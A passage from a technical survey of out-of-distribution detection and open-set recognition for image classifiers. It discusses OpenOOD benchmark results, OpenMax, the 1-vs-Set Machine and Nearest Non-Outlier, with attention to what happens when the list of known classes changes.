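| Outlier exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 | 88.3 / 81.4 | 84.8 / 89.0 | not tested |

No method performs best on every dataset. ASH, which deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing the logits, ranks first in the table on ImageNet-1K but last on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour score does well on CIFAR-10 but does worse than the plain softmax score on the near images of ImageNet-1K. Outlier exposure helps most when the unknown test images resemble the auxiliary ones, as Tiny ImageNet resembles TIN-597.

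The best near result on ImageNet-1K was 82.2%, from combining ASH with AugMix, a training method that blends altered copies of each image. This detector still gives a near unknown image a higher score than a known one in almost one comparison out of five. Group averages also hide large differences between datasets. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance with a ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 89.8% on Textures but only 63.7% on iNaturalist.

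On ImageNet-1K, the best methods computed scores from ordinary classifiers, while on CIFAR, methods with special training did better. The ImageNet result is useful for anyone whose list of classes changes often, because applying a new scoring rule to each release is much easier than repeating a special training procedure.

OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" setting, which adds corrupted photographs, pictures in other styles and newly collected photographs of the known classes to the known test images. The detector should accept them all. In this setting, the near AUROC of the softmax score on ImageNet-1K fell from 76.0% to 60.8%, and most other methods also lost more than ten points. MOS, the method that groups similar classes, lost the least, falling from 72.9% to 66.2%. The classifier's accuracy also fell, from 76.2% to 54.4%, so some rejections of the added images would have prevented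 a wrong label, but the benchmark counts them all as mistakes.

### Where results stand in 2026

The official leaderboard page, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings, four for the standard setting and two for the full-spectrum one. GitPedia's *OpenOOD*, a copy of the project's documentation from June 2026, still lists version 1.5, from June 2023, as the latest release, though the software has since grown to more than 60 methods. The developers hope to build version 2.0 for text and for models that combine text and images, but they don't mention changing class lists in their plans. An extension by other researchers, GitHub's *OpenOOD-VLM*, covers detectors based on image-text models and keeps OpenOOD's datasets.

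Recent papers report much better figures on the same ImageNet-1K test, largely because they use stronger networks. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports that the maximum logit of a ConvNeXtV2 network reached 84.1% on SSB-hard and 88.8% on NINCO, an average of 86.4%, against 76.5% for the ResNet-50 above. But that network was first trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the SSB-hard classes, so it may have learned to name many of the "unknown" classes before it was trained on the official list. The benchmark fixes the list of classes a classifier can name but does not restrict the data used in earlier training.

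Better networks have also changed the ranking of detectors. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) used a small Swin Transformer, on which ASH had an average AUROC of 45.4%, worse than chance. The paper's own method had an average FPR95 of 39.2%, compared with 57.9% for the softmax score, but its FPR95 on SSB-hard was 70.0%. The FPR95 figures may follow OpenOOD's reversed definition. A team that replaces its network at a new release therefore has to compare detectors again.

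*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) creates a harder test by taking its unknown images from ImageNet's own validation set. Across 21 detectors and eight classifiers, the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. Variants of Mahalanobis distance were the best or within 2.3 points of the best for every classifier, while methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group. This is nearly the reverse of the ResNet-50 results above. In the same paper, cleaning 11 popular sets of unknown images lowered FPR95 on all of them, from 22.6% to 12.2% on average, so many of the apparent errors on those sets came from the test images rather than the detectors.

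### What the protocol cannot measure

OpenOOD trains, fits and tests with a single list of classes, so $Y_{\text{train}}$, $Y_{\text{fit}}$ and $Y_{\text{test}}$ are always equal. It has no later time at which $Y_{\text{use}}(t)$ could differ from them. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar assumption in machine learning generally, that distributions stay the same between training and use.

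OpenOOD does not test whether a threshold from one version of a classifier works for the next. Neither AUROC nor FPR95 evaluates a threshold chosen beforehand, so two versions could have identical results in every OpenOOD table even if the old threshold made the new version reject nearly every input.

The protocol also can't show how well a detector works on recently added classes, because every known class enters training at the same time. Reporting the usual average after an update wouldn't help much. Suppose a classifier has 95 old classes and 5 new ones, with the same number of test images per class. If the AUROC is 90% for images of the old classes and 50% for those of the new ones, the overall AUROC is $0.95 \times 90 + 0.05 \times 50 = 88\%$. This is only two points below the figure for the old classes, even though the detector does no better than chance on the new ones.

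Finally, no unknown class ever becomes known in OpenOOD. Its two ImageNet lists come close to such a case. The 800 classes that serve as auxiliary outliers for ImageNet-200 are known classes in ImageNet-1K, and both lists have the same unknown test sets. The near-OOD AUROC of the softmax score is 83.3% with 200 classes and 76.0% with 1,000. But the shorter list uses a ResNet-18 and the longer one a ResNet-50, and neither network was built by extending the other, so the comparison can't show what adding 800 classes does to an existing detector. A benchmark that measured this could reuse most of the same images.

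### The case for a fixed list

The classes a classifier can name stay the same between releases. For each release, a team that has kept its data can retrain the network on all current classes, recompute the detector's statistics, set a new threshold and test on images from outside the new list. The fixed-class assumption then holds until the next release, so the team can use OpenOOD to choose a detector for that network and list.

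A fixed list also lets researchers compare work from different groups. A benchmark with a changing list has to specify which classes arrive, in what order, how many at a time and how much old data remains available, and each of these choices can affect the ranking of methods. Even with fixed lists, results were already incomparable because researchers used different datasets.

This defence is convincing for teams that can retrain fully for each release. With ImageNet-1K, they would have to go through all 1.2 million training images each time, and clean the unknown test images and any auxiliary outliers against the new class list. Some teams no longer have the old data, or need a new class to work before full retraining can finish. Keeping data also carries a risk, as Zhang and colleagues point out that the features a nearest-neighbour detector stores are open to privacy attacks. A comparison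 of 450 combinations of incremental learning and detection, discussed later, includes measured results for full retraining.

Even if a team retrains the model for each release, testing each release separately isn't enough. Two releases with an AUROC of 90% may give different results for many individual images, and a user whose image the old version accepted will notice if the new one rejects it. To find such cases, the team would have to run both versions on the same images.

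### Grading unknown images by distance

OpenOOD treats every image as either known or unknown. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that no sharp line separates the two. They compare the problem to the sorites paradox, which is about how many grains one can take from a heap of sand before it stops being a heap. Class labels don't settle whether an image is known or unknown. For example, "African elephant" may be a known class and "African bush elephant" an unknown one, and a photograph with the unknown label "athlete" may show a T-shirt, which is a known class.

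Their benchmark, IS-OOD, grades images by how far they are from the known classes. It uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. Long and colleagues combined class names with descriptions of style, such as a type of image or alteration, in short texts. From these texts they learned a rotation of CLIP's features that puts the content in the first half of the vector and the style in the second. The split works fairly well. CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-1K is 70.1% with all its features, 67.5% with the content half and 7.3% with the style half.

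With $g(x)$ for the content half, the semantic shift of an image is its distance to the nearest known image:

$$D_{\text{sem}}(x) = \min_{x' \in D_{\text{known}}} \text{dist}\big(g(x),\, g(x')\big)$$

In practice, they use the tenth-nearest image to reduce noise. They measure covariate shift the same way, using the style half. They then divide 11.6 million images from ImageNet-21K into eight levels of each shift, which gives 64 subsets. The known classes come from ImageNet-1K.

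Long and colleagues tested eight detectors on a ResNet-50. For most of them, AUROC was nearly 40 points higher at the largest semantic shift than at the smallest. They also fitted a straight line through the results at the eight levels. The slope was 5.6 points of AUROC per level for the softmax score, 6.6 for nearest neighbour and 3.5 for Mahalanobis distance. GradNorm, which uses gradients, and RankFeat, which uses simplified features, had slopes of only 1.3 and 0.8. Covariate shift had much less effect, with slopes of about 2 points or fewer for every detector. When they left out the images closest to the known classes, the average AUROC of the softmax score rose from 68.0% to 79.5%.

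A single AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many borderline images a test contains. The grading is also imperfect because it relies on CLIP's measure of similarity, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP's text and image features don't align perfectly. On a second set of computer-generated images with extreme styles, such as paper cut-outs, several detectors did better as the style became stranger. They apparently reacted to style as if it were a new class, which is consistent with the drop in performance in OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting.

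The grades change when the list of known classes changes. As with a nearest-neighbour detector's bank, adding known images can reduce an unknown image's distance to the known classes but never increase it. If "wolf" joins the list, photographs of coyotes may move from a high level to a low one. If the remaining unknown images moved down by one level on average, the slope above suggests that the softmax score would lose roughly 5.6 points of AUROC, even if the detector were as good as before at every level. A tester could separate this effect from real damage to the detector by grading the images again after each addition. IS-OOD has only one list and doesn't do this.

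### Do detectors answer the right question?

Li and colleagues make the more basic objection that scores based on logits or features don't measure whether an input belongs to an unknown class. A logit score indicates whether the classifier is unsure which known label to assign, and a feature score indicates whether the input looks unusual to the network. The network that couldn't separate dogs from cats is one of their examples, but they also tested the argument on ImageNet-1K.

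A classifier can be uncertain about known images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure about them. When Li and colleagues used only such photographs as known images, logit-based detectors had an AUROC of only about 0.6 against unknown images from the ImageNet-OOD dataset. A classifier can also be confident about unknown images. On pictures of striped textures, logit-based detectors did no better than chance. Across 14 networks, the average FPR95 of logit-based detectors was above 60%.

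For features, they built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unknown images, which gives it information no real detector has. They call its remaining errors irreducible. They also restricted Mahalanobis distance to the directions in feature space that worked best for a particular set of unknown images. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. So nobody can choose the right features for a detector without knowing which unknown classes will appear.

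Li and colleagues give a small example of why even a perfect model of the known inputs isn't enough for the best detection. Suppose known inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and unknown inputs follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. Using the true density of the known inputs as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A score that treats lower values as more familiar gives 92.1%, although it is a very poor model of the known inputs. If the unknown inputs had a mean of −2 instead, the second score would fall to 7.9%, while the first would stay at 85.5%. So if the class at 2 joined the list of known classes and one at −2 remained unknown, a detector tuned to the old list would tend to rate unknown inputs as more familiar than known ones.

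The evidence shows that these scores are imperfect proxies, but they can still be useful. Li and colleagues found that even DINOv2, a very large network trained on unlabeled images, left more than 5% irreducible error on ImageNet-OOD, so the oracle's AUROC was still close to 95%. Some of that error may not be truly irreducible, because the oracle is linear and a more flexible classifier might separate more of the images. The larger problem is that the best real detectors scored below the oracle, and no one can choose the right features in advance.

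Other results suggest that some of the trouble comes from learning features only from the known classes. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier built on DINOv2's features beat an ordinary one of the same size in every OOD detection test they ran on ImageNet-1K. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses such a network unchanged and without class labels. With features from the newer DINOv3, both its own score and Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 better as the network grew. Li and colleagues also found that larger networks help, though slowly on hard cases.

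The features of a general-purpose network have a practical advantage when the list changes. Retraining the three-class network with dogs can make it distinguish them from cats, which adding a dog output to its frozen features won't do. Retraining may also help with other animals that are still unknown. A general-purpose network may distinguish all of these animals before anyone decides which ones to put on the list. Its features also don't change with the list, so the stored means of old classes stay valid.

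## The 1-vs-Set Machine and OpenMax: rejecting unknown classes from a fixed list

Computer vision researchers studied how to reject unknown classes before most of the detectors above existed. They called the task open-set recognition, in which a classifier must label inputs from known classes correctly and reject inputs from classes absent from training. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) gave the first formal definition.

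### Open space risk

Scheirer and colleagues started with the linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates one class from the others with a flat boundary, placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on both sides. Everything on one side of the boundary counts as the class. If the class is "dog" and the other training classes are frogs and birds, a raccoon that falls on the dog side is labeled "dog", however far it is from every dog in training. The training dogs fill only a small part of that side. The researchers call the space far from known data "open space", because there is no basis there for choosing one label over another.

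Open space risk is the share of the positively labelled region that is open space. Let $f(x)$ be 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere, and let $S_o$ be a large ball that contains both the training examples and the open space $O$. Then

$$R_O(f) = \frac{\int_O f(x)\,dx}{\int_{S_o} f(x)\,dx}$$

Suppose the training data fit in a ball of radius $r_y$ at the centre of $S_o$, a larger ball of radius $r_o$, and the half-space's boundary passes through that centre. In $d$ dimensions, the half-space has a risk of $1-(r_y/r_o)^d$. If $d=2$ and $r_o=100r_y$, the risk is 99.99%.

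Open-set recognition then means choosing $f$ to minimise

$$R_O(f) + \lambda_r R_E(f)$$

where $R_E$ is the error on the training data and $\lambda_r$ sets its weight. This sum is not enough by itself. A classifier that accepts only a tiny region around each training dog would do well on both terms and reject nearly every new dog. The definition therefore restricts $f$ to a chosen family of functions, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

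### From a half-space to a slab

The 1-vs-Set Machine uses slabs. It starts with an ordinary linear SVM and adds a second plane parallel to the boundary, so that the class occupies the space between the two. The planes initially sit at the lowest and highest scores of the positive training examples. The algorithm then moves each plane from one training score to the next, looking for the lowest total of training error and slab risk. The main part of the slab risk is

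$$\frac{w}{w_+} + \frac{w_+}{w}$$

where $w$ is the thickness of the slab and $w_+$ the thickness that just contains the positive examples. The first term penalises a slab that is too thick and the second one that is too thin, so the sum is smallest at $w = w_+$. Two further terms let the user decide how much room to leave near each plane.

To describe how hard a test is, Scheirer and colleagues defined its openness:

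$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

The target classes are those the system has to identify. In one experiment, the system had to recognise 12 people in a test that also included 82 strangers. Openness was $1-\sqrt{24/106}$, or 52%. Without the strangers, it would have been 0. If one of the strangers became the thirteenth known person, openness would fall only to 51%, even though the correct decision about every photograph of that person would change.

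Accuracy is a poor measure for such tests. A classifier that finds one of 100 positive images and rejects all 100,000 negative ones is 99.9% accurate. Scheirer and colleagues instead used the F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of accepted images that are correct) and recall (the share of positive images accepted). The classifier in this example has an F-measure of 2%.

The 1-vs-Set Machine and the ordinary SVM had similar F-measures when the test included only the 12 known people, but the difference became large as strangers were added. The object recognition test had 88 classes, and its unknown images came from a different collection than the training images. When the classifiers were trained on only three negative classes, an openness of 82%, the 1-vs-Set Machine made 8,129 fewer false positives than the linear SVM.

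But a slab still extends forever in every direction parallel to its planes. Scheirer and colleagues give it an open space risk of zero because its share of a ball's volume approaches zero as the ball grows. This compares the slab with the whole ball, whereas their original ratio compares open space with the positively labelled region. In two dimensions, if the training data lie within 1 unit of the centre of a circle of radius 100, a slab running from the centre line to 1 unit away covers 0.6% of the circle, while the half-space covers 50%. By the original ratio, 99.2% of the slab is open space, which is hardly better than the half-space's 99.99%.

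*Probability Models for Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Jain and Boult, 2014) dealt with this through compact abating probability models, in which the probability of belonging to a class decreases as a point moves away from the known data into open space. If the probability is below the threshold everywhere beyond some distance $r$, the classifier can accept only points within $r$ of known data, so the accepted region is bounded. *Open Vision*, the project page of Boult's laboratory at the University of Colorado (UCCS), describes two SVM variants built on this idea.

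Among the scores introduced earlier, Mahalanobis distance meets the same requirement because it accepts a bounded region around each class mean in feature space. The maximum logit does not, because the last layer is linear and stretching a feature vector in a favourable direction raises the logit without limit.

### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) brought the idea to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces the softmax function without changing the trained network. It treats an image's logits as a point, the activation vector $v(x) = (f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x))$. Images of the same class tend to produce similar activation vectors. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also gives fairly high logits for great white sharks and whales, but not for baseballs. An image with a high hammerhead logit whose other logits don't fit this pattern may not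 show a hammerhead.

Before use, OpenMax needs a calibration on the training images. For each class $j$, it averages the activation vectors of the images that the network classifies correctly, which gives the mean activation vector $\mu_j$. It then measures the distance from each of those images to $\mu_j$ and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances. The Weibull is a standard distribution for extreme values, and only the extremes matter here, because they show how far a genuine member of the class can be from its mean. The fit gives three numbers per class, $\tau_j$, $\lambda_j$ and $\kappa_j$. For an image farther than $\tau_j$ from the mean, the estimated probability that it is an outlier is

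$$W_j(x) = 1-\exp\left[-\left(\frac{\lVert v(x)-\mu_j\rVert-\tau_j}{\lambda_j}\right)^{\kappa_j}\right]$$

and for closer images it is 0. (The formula printed in the paper's algorithm lacks the "1 −", which would penalise images for being close to the mean and contradicts the accompanying text.)

To classify a new image, OpenMax ranks the logits and reduces the top $\alpha$ of them. The logit at rank $i$ becomes

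$$\hat f_{(i)} = f_{(i)}\left(1-\frac{\alpha-i}{\alpha}\,W_{(i)}(x)\right)$$

so the highest-ranked classes can lose the most. Everything taken away goes to an extra output for "unknown", $\hat f_0 = \sum_i (f_{(i)}-\hat f_{(i)})$. OpenMax then applies softmax to all $K+1$ values. It rejects the image if "unknown" comes first or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Take the three-class network again, with made-up numbers and $\alpha = 3$. A photograph of a dog has logits of 6 for cat, 1 for airplane and 0 for truck, so softmax makes it a cat with probability 0.991. Suppose it is far from the typical cat pattern, with $W = 0.9$ for cat and $W = 1$ for airplane. The cat logit falls to 2.4 and the airplane logit to 0.67, and the unknown output receives the missing 3.93. The probability of "unknown" is then 0.79 and that of cat 0.17, so OpenMax rejects the photograph. For a real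 cat with the same logits for cat and airplane but $W = 0.05$ for cat, the cat probability would still be 0.986. (Two images with identical logits would of course have identical distances, so the real cat's truck logit would have to differ a little.)

The extra output also bounds the accepted region. If the top logit grows to a very large $M$ while the others stay near 0, the activation vector moves away from every class mean and $W$ approaches 1. With $\alpha = 10$, the top class then keeps only $0.1M$ and "unknown" gets $0.9M$. But the bound applies to activation vectors, not images. If a network gives dogs the same logits as cats, as the three-class network roughly did, OpenMax will accept the dogs as cats.

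Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early image network that classified 57.1% of ImageNet's validation images correctly. The test set had 50,000 images from the 1,000 known classes, 15,000 from 360 classes that an earlier version of ImageNet had included, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which are artificial patterns that people can't recognise but a network confidently assigns to a class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points, and 9,847 more than the network without rejection. Its F-measure was 0.595, against 0.407 for a 1-vs-Set Machine using the same activation vectors.

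Half of the images to be rejected were fooling images, on which OpenMax did especially well, so the overall gain is weaker evidence of how well it rejects ordinary photographs of new classes. Bendale and Boult also expect OpenMax to fail to reject unknown classes that are close variants of known ones, such as another species of shark.

### A new class changes every mean

OpenMax is harder to update than a feature-based detector because each activation vector has one number per known class, so adding a class adds a dimension. Even if the developer freezes the old network and only attaches a new output, every old class mean lacks one coordinate, the average value of the new logit for images of that class.

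The old Weibull fits no longer apply either. With Euclidean distance, let $d$ be an image's old distance to its class mean, $a$ its new logit and $\bar a$ the average new logit for its class. The new distance is

$$d' = \sqrt{d^2 + (a-\bar a)^2}$$

which is never smaller than $d$. Suppose a class has $\tau = 3$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\kappa = 2$. An image at distance 3 has an outlier probability of 0. If its new logit differs from the class average by 2, its distance becomes 3.61 and the old fit gives it an outlier probability of 0.31. Keeping the old fits would therefore make OpenMax reject more images of the old classes.

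Adding a class to a list of 1,000 requires completing the 1,000 existing class means, computing one new mean and fitting 1,001 Weibull distributions. The developer also has to check which old images the network still classifies correctly, since only those count towards the means. These steps require the old training images or their stored features, which a Mahalanobis detector on the same frozen network does not need.

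### Does a better classifier reject better?

By 2021, researchers had proposed many specialised methods for open-set recognition. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked whether an ordinary classifier with better training would do as well. They first trained three methods on the standard benchmarks, which split a dataset's classes into known and unknown, and found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC for detecting the unknown ones.

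They then took networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes from the larger ImageNet collection, a hard set close to the known classes in its tree of concepts and an easy set farther away. OpenOOD's SSB-hard comes from the hard set. Across different kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy one. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer did better than its accuracy predicted, but it had been pretrained on some of the "unknown" classes.

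Vaze and colleagues also tested whether improving a given classifier improves its detection, since a correlation between networks doesn't show this. On Tiny ImageNet, with 20 known and 180 unknown classes, they trained a small network for longer and with stronger image alterations, among other changes. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2%, and the AUROC of the maximum logit rose from 69.6% to 83.0%. Earlier papers had compared their methods with a softmax baseline of 57.7%, from a network trained for only 30 epochs. Over six benchmarks, the improved baseline beat the best published results by an average of 0.7 points. When the strongest specialised method got the same training improvements, it performed almost the same as the baseline.

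Accuracy doesn't explain all of the gain. Longer training with a better schedule added 13 points of accuracy but only about 5 of AUROC. A later step that added label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, raised accuracy by 1.7 points and AUROC by 4.6.

Vaze and colleagues also found that difficulty depends little on openness and much more on how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Moving from the easy to the hard ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by 5 to 6 points. Increasing the number of randomly chosen unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered it by only about 0.6 points, even though this raises openness from 18% to 59% by the formula above.

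Recent applications with moderate accuracy are consistent with this finding. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) uses it as a simple strategy for improving rejection. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) reports a classifier with 55% to 74% accuracy on known seizure types. Its AUROC for unknown types was only 64% with energy and 55% with softmax, which the paper attributes partly to the weak classifier.

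The link is less useful when accuracy is already very high, as Vaze and colleagues had suspected. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), two networks identified known animals with accuracies of 99.5% and 99.9%, a gap of 0.4 percentage points. At a threshold that accepted one unknown animal in a thousand, they correctly identified 93.6% and 96.1% of the known ones, a gap of 2.5 points. *ApexID* (2026) also studied the recognition of individual animals, and found that the methods that did best with known individuals were not necessarily the best when unknown ones appeared.

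All these classifiers learned their known classes together. The comparison of 450 combinations of incremental learning and detection methods addresses whether the link also holds when a network learns its classes in steps.

### OOD detection and open-set recognition compared

Open-set recognition and OOD detection developed largely separately, with different benchmarks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) ran methods from each field on the other's tests. For OOD detection, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used images from six other datasets as unknowns. For open-set recognition, they took the known and unknown classes from the same dataset or from closely related ones. Methods that did well on one kind of test generally did well on the other.

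They also built a larger test that separates new classes from known classes with a changed appearance, such as drawings or corrupted photographs. These are the average AUROCs with ordinary training:

| Score | CIFAR-10 against other datasets | Open-set benchmarks | Large test: changed appearance | Large test: new classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 93.4 | 88.9 | 75.5 | 80.7 |
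| Maximum logit | 94.4 | 90.3 | 77.9 | 80.7 |
| Energy | 94.5 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 80.6 |

Wang and colleagues recommend the maximum logit and energy because they do well across all the tests. But on the large test, their advantage comes entirely from flagging images whose appearance has changed, and the three scores are practically tied on new classes. Flagging a drawing of a known class isn't always desirable, and OpenOOD's full-spectrum setting counts it as a mistake.

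To reconcile the two views, Wang and colleagues propose outlier-aware accuracy. It counts a decision as correct if the detector accepts an image that the classifier labels correctly, or rejects one that the classifier would get wrong. The average over all thresholds was 0.661 for softmax, 0.658 for maximum logit and 0.655 for energy, so softmax is now slightly ahead.

Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of the maximum logit from 94.4% to 98.6% on the CIFAR-10 tests but, surprisingly, made detection worse on the large tests. There, ordinary training averaged 82.7%, compared with 78.9% for outlier exposure with scene photographs as auxiliary images and 71.5% with a general collection of web images. As in OpenOOD, the benefit depended on how closely the auxiliary images resembled the unknown test images. Wang and colleagues found that detection got worse as the distance between the two sets grew.

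Wang and colleagues also write that the link between accuracy and detection reverses on large datasets, but they give little evidence for it. Vaze and colleagues tested many networks on ImageNet and found that the more accurate ones tended to be better at detecting new classes.

### What open-set recognition kept fixed

Before this work, most tests of image classifiers contained only images from the training classes. Open-set recognition added images from other classes but kept the fixed-class assumption that the list of known classes never changes during a test. In the face experiment, the number of strangers grew from 0 to 82 while the known people remained the same 12, and a stranger who appeared many times still counted as unknown. OpenMax likewise puts every rejected image into a single "unknown" output, whether the images come from one new class or a hundred. Bendale and Boult leave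 it to the system's designer to decide what to do with the rejected images. One option they mention is to have people label the images and add their classes to the classifier, which is what their earlier method, Nearest Non-Outlier, was built to do.

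## Nearest Non-Outlier: adding rejected classes to the classifier

Nearest Non-Outlier (NNO) rejects images that lie far from every known class. Once people have labelled the rejected images, it adds each new class by storing one average feature vector. Bendale and Boult designed it for open-world recognition, their term for rejecting unfamiliar images, as in open-set recognition, and then learning the classes they belong to.

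### The definition

Let $K_t$ be the set of known classes at time $t$, and let it contain $k$ classes. A solution to open-world recognition has three parts:

1. A recognition function $F$ gives each input the label of a known class or the label 0, for "unknown". It uses one scoring function $f_i$ per known class and a novelty detector, which decides from all the scores whether the input is unknown. Each $f_i$ has to limit open space risk, the share of the accepted region that is far from training data.
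2. A labelling process turns the rejected inputs into labelled data $D_t$. If these contain $m$ new classes, the known set becomes $K_{t+1} = K_t \cup \{k+1, \dots, k+m\}$.
3. An incremental learning function takes the $k$ existing scoring functions and $D_t$ and returns $k+m$ scoring functions, each of which again has to limit open space risk.

Bendale and Boult would like every part automated, but they assume that people do the labelling. They require incremental learning because full retraining was slow at the time, when a network for 1,000 classes took five or six days to train.

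Two theorems describe scoring functions that meet the requirement on open space risk. The first covers sums, with non-negative weights, of the compact abating probability models described earlier. Each model accepts only a bounded region, and a finite number of bounded regions together are still bounded, so some threshold on the sum makes open space risk as small as desired. The second theorem extends this to distances measured after a linear transformation of the features, including one that reduces the number of dimensions.

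The theorems give only limited guarantees. Bendale and Boult warn that a classifier with zero open space risk may hardly generalise beyond its training examples. Reducing dimensions also makes the classifier ignore some directions in the original feature space, so the accepted region extends without limit in those directions, much like the slab of the 1-vs-Set Machine. The theorem bounds this region's volume only inside a large ball, and for a non-zero risk the bound can grow exponentially with the number of dropped dimensions.

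### Why softmax does not work here

NNO is based on the nearest class mean classifier, which represents each class by the average of its feature vectors and assigns an image to the nearest average. The usual version turns distances into probabilities with softmax. Bendale and Boult point out that these probabilities change with every added class and don't fall as an image moves away from all the known classes.

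Suppose two classes have means at 0 and 4 on a line, and the weight of each class is $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is the distance to its mean. At the point 1, the first class has a probability of 0.982. At −10, far from both means, its probability is within about $10^{-21}$ of 1. So a threshold on the probability would reject the nearby point before the distant one. In an ImageNet test, rejecting images with low softmax probabilities worked about as badly as never rejecting any.

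### How Nearest Non-Outlier works

NNO scores an image with features $x$ for class $i$ as

$$f_i(x) = c\left(1-\frac{\lVert W^{\top}x - W^{\top}\mu_i\rVert}{\tau}\right)$$

where $\mu_i$ is the class mean, $W$ a matrix that transforms the features, $\tau$ a distance, and $c$ a positive constant that is the same for every class. The score is positive only within a distance of $\tau$ from the mean. If no class has a positive score, NNO labels the image "unknown". Otherwise it chooses the class with the highest score, which is the one with the nearest mean.

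Before use, the developer fits $W$ to an initial set of classes so that images end up closer to their own class mean than to the others. To choose $\tau$, the developer treats some of the initial classes as known and the rest as unknown, and finds the value with the best F-measure. The developer repeats this with several splits and averages the resulting values.

To add a class, NNO averages the features of that class's labelled images and stores the mean as $\mu_{k+1}$. This requires no old images and leaves the existing parameters unchanged. In OpenMax, by contrast, a new class adds a coordinate to every existing mean.

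In this made-up two-dimensional example, $W$ leaves the features unchanged and $\tau = 2$. The known classes are cat, with mean (0, 0), and truck, with mean (6, 0). A photograph of a dog at (2, 2) is 2.83 from the cat mean and 4.47 from the truck mean, so NNO rejects it. A person labels it "dog", and NNO stores (2, 2) as the mean of the new class. The table shows what happens to this photograph and three others, all more than 4 units from the truck mean.

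| Photograph | Position | Distance to cat mean | Distance to dog mean | Decision before | Decision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dog | (2, 2) | 2.83 | 0 | unknown | dog |
| Second dog | (2.5, 3) | 3.91 | 1.12 | unknown | dog |
| Fox | (3, 3.5) | 4.61 | 1.80 | unknown | dog |
| Unusual cat | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.70 | 1.13 | cat | dog |

The second dog gets the right label although nobody labelled it. But the fox, which belongs to no known class, is now classified as a dog too, and the unusual cat no longer gets its correct label. Adding a mean can only enlarge the accepted region, as with the Mahalanobis detector when its covariance stays fixed.

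When the set of classes changes, the set of means changes with it, but $W$ and $\tau$ stay as they were fitted on the initial classes. If those were all vehicles, $W$ may have shrunk the directions that separate dogs from foxes. NNO also uses the same $\tau$ for every class, although some classes vary more than others. Suppose a class has two-dimensional features that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. If no other class is close by, NNO accepts a share of $1-e^{-\tau^2/2\sigma^2}$ of the class. With $\tau = 2$, that is 86% for $\sigma = 1$ but 39% for $\sigma = 2$. If a developer chose $\tau$ for compact initial classes and then added a more varied one, NNO would still reject most members of the new class.

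### The ImageNet experiments

Bendale and Boult tested NNO on the 2010 edition of ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. They treated 500 classes as known and the other 500 as unknown. The features were counts of 1,000 small visual patterns. This representation was designed by hand, and learned features have since replaced it. In one series of tests, they fitted $W$ and $\tau$ on 50 classes and then added 50 at a time until there were 200. In the other, they started with 200 classes and added 100 at a time until there were 500. The tests also included images from 100, 200 or 500 unknown classes.

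They define the open-world error as the sum of two rates:

$$\epsilon_{\text{OW}} = \epsilon_K + \frac{1}{N'}\sum_{j=1}^{N'} \left[F(x_j) \neq \text{unknown}\right]$$

The first term, $\epsilon_K$, is the share of known-class test images that get a wrong label, including "unknown". The second is the share of the $N'$ unknown-class images that the system fails to reject. The sum can be as high as 2. A system that rejects everything has an error of 1, and so does one that labels every known image correctly but never rejects anything. The two rates count equally, however many images of each kind there are.

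In the largest test, with 500 known and 500 unknown classes, NNO's accuracy was almost 74% higher than that of the nearest class mean classifier, which can't reject. NNO did about as well on this test as that classifier did on known classes alone. The results varied by only about one percentage point between selections of classes. Fitting $W$ took 15 hours with 50 classes and 22 hours with 200, while adding a class only required computing an average.

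As known classes were added, NNO's accuracy on tests that included unknown classes approached its accuracy on tests without them. Bendale and Boult suggest that recognition with a very large number of known classes becomes much like open-world recognition. However, accuracy on known classes alone was falling, and so was the share of test images that came from unknown classes. With 100 unknown classes and equal numbers of images per class, that share fell from two thirds with 50 known classes to one third with 200. The narrowing gap is therefore weak evidence that the detector itself works well as classes are added.

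### Updating the metric and the threshold

De Rosa, Mensink and Caputo (2016), in *Online Open World Recognition*, objected that a metric and threshold from the initial classes go out of date. Their version updates everything after each labelled image. If the image is the $n$-th of class $y$, the class mean becomes

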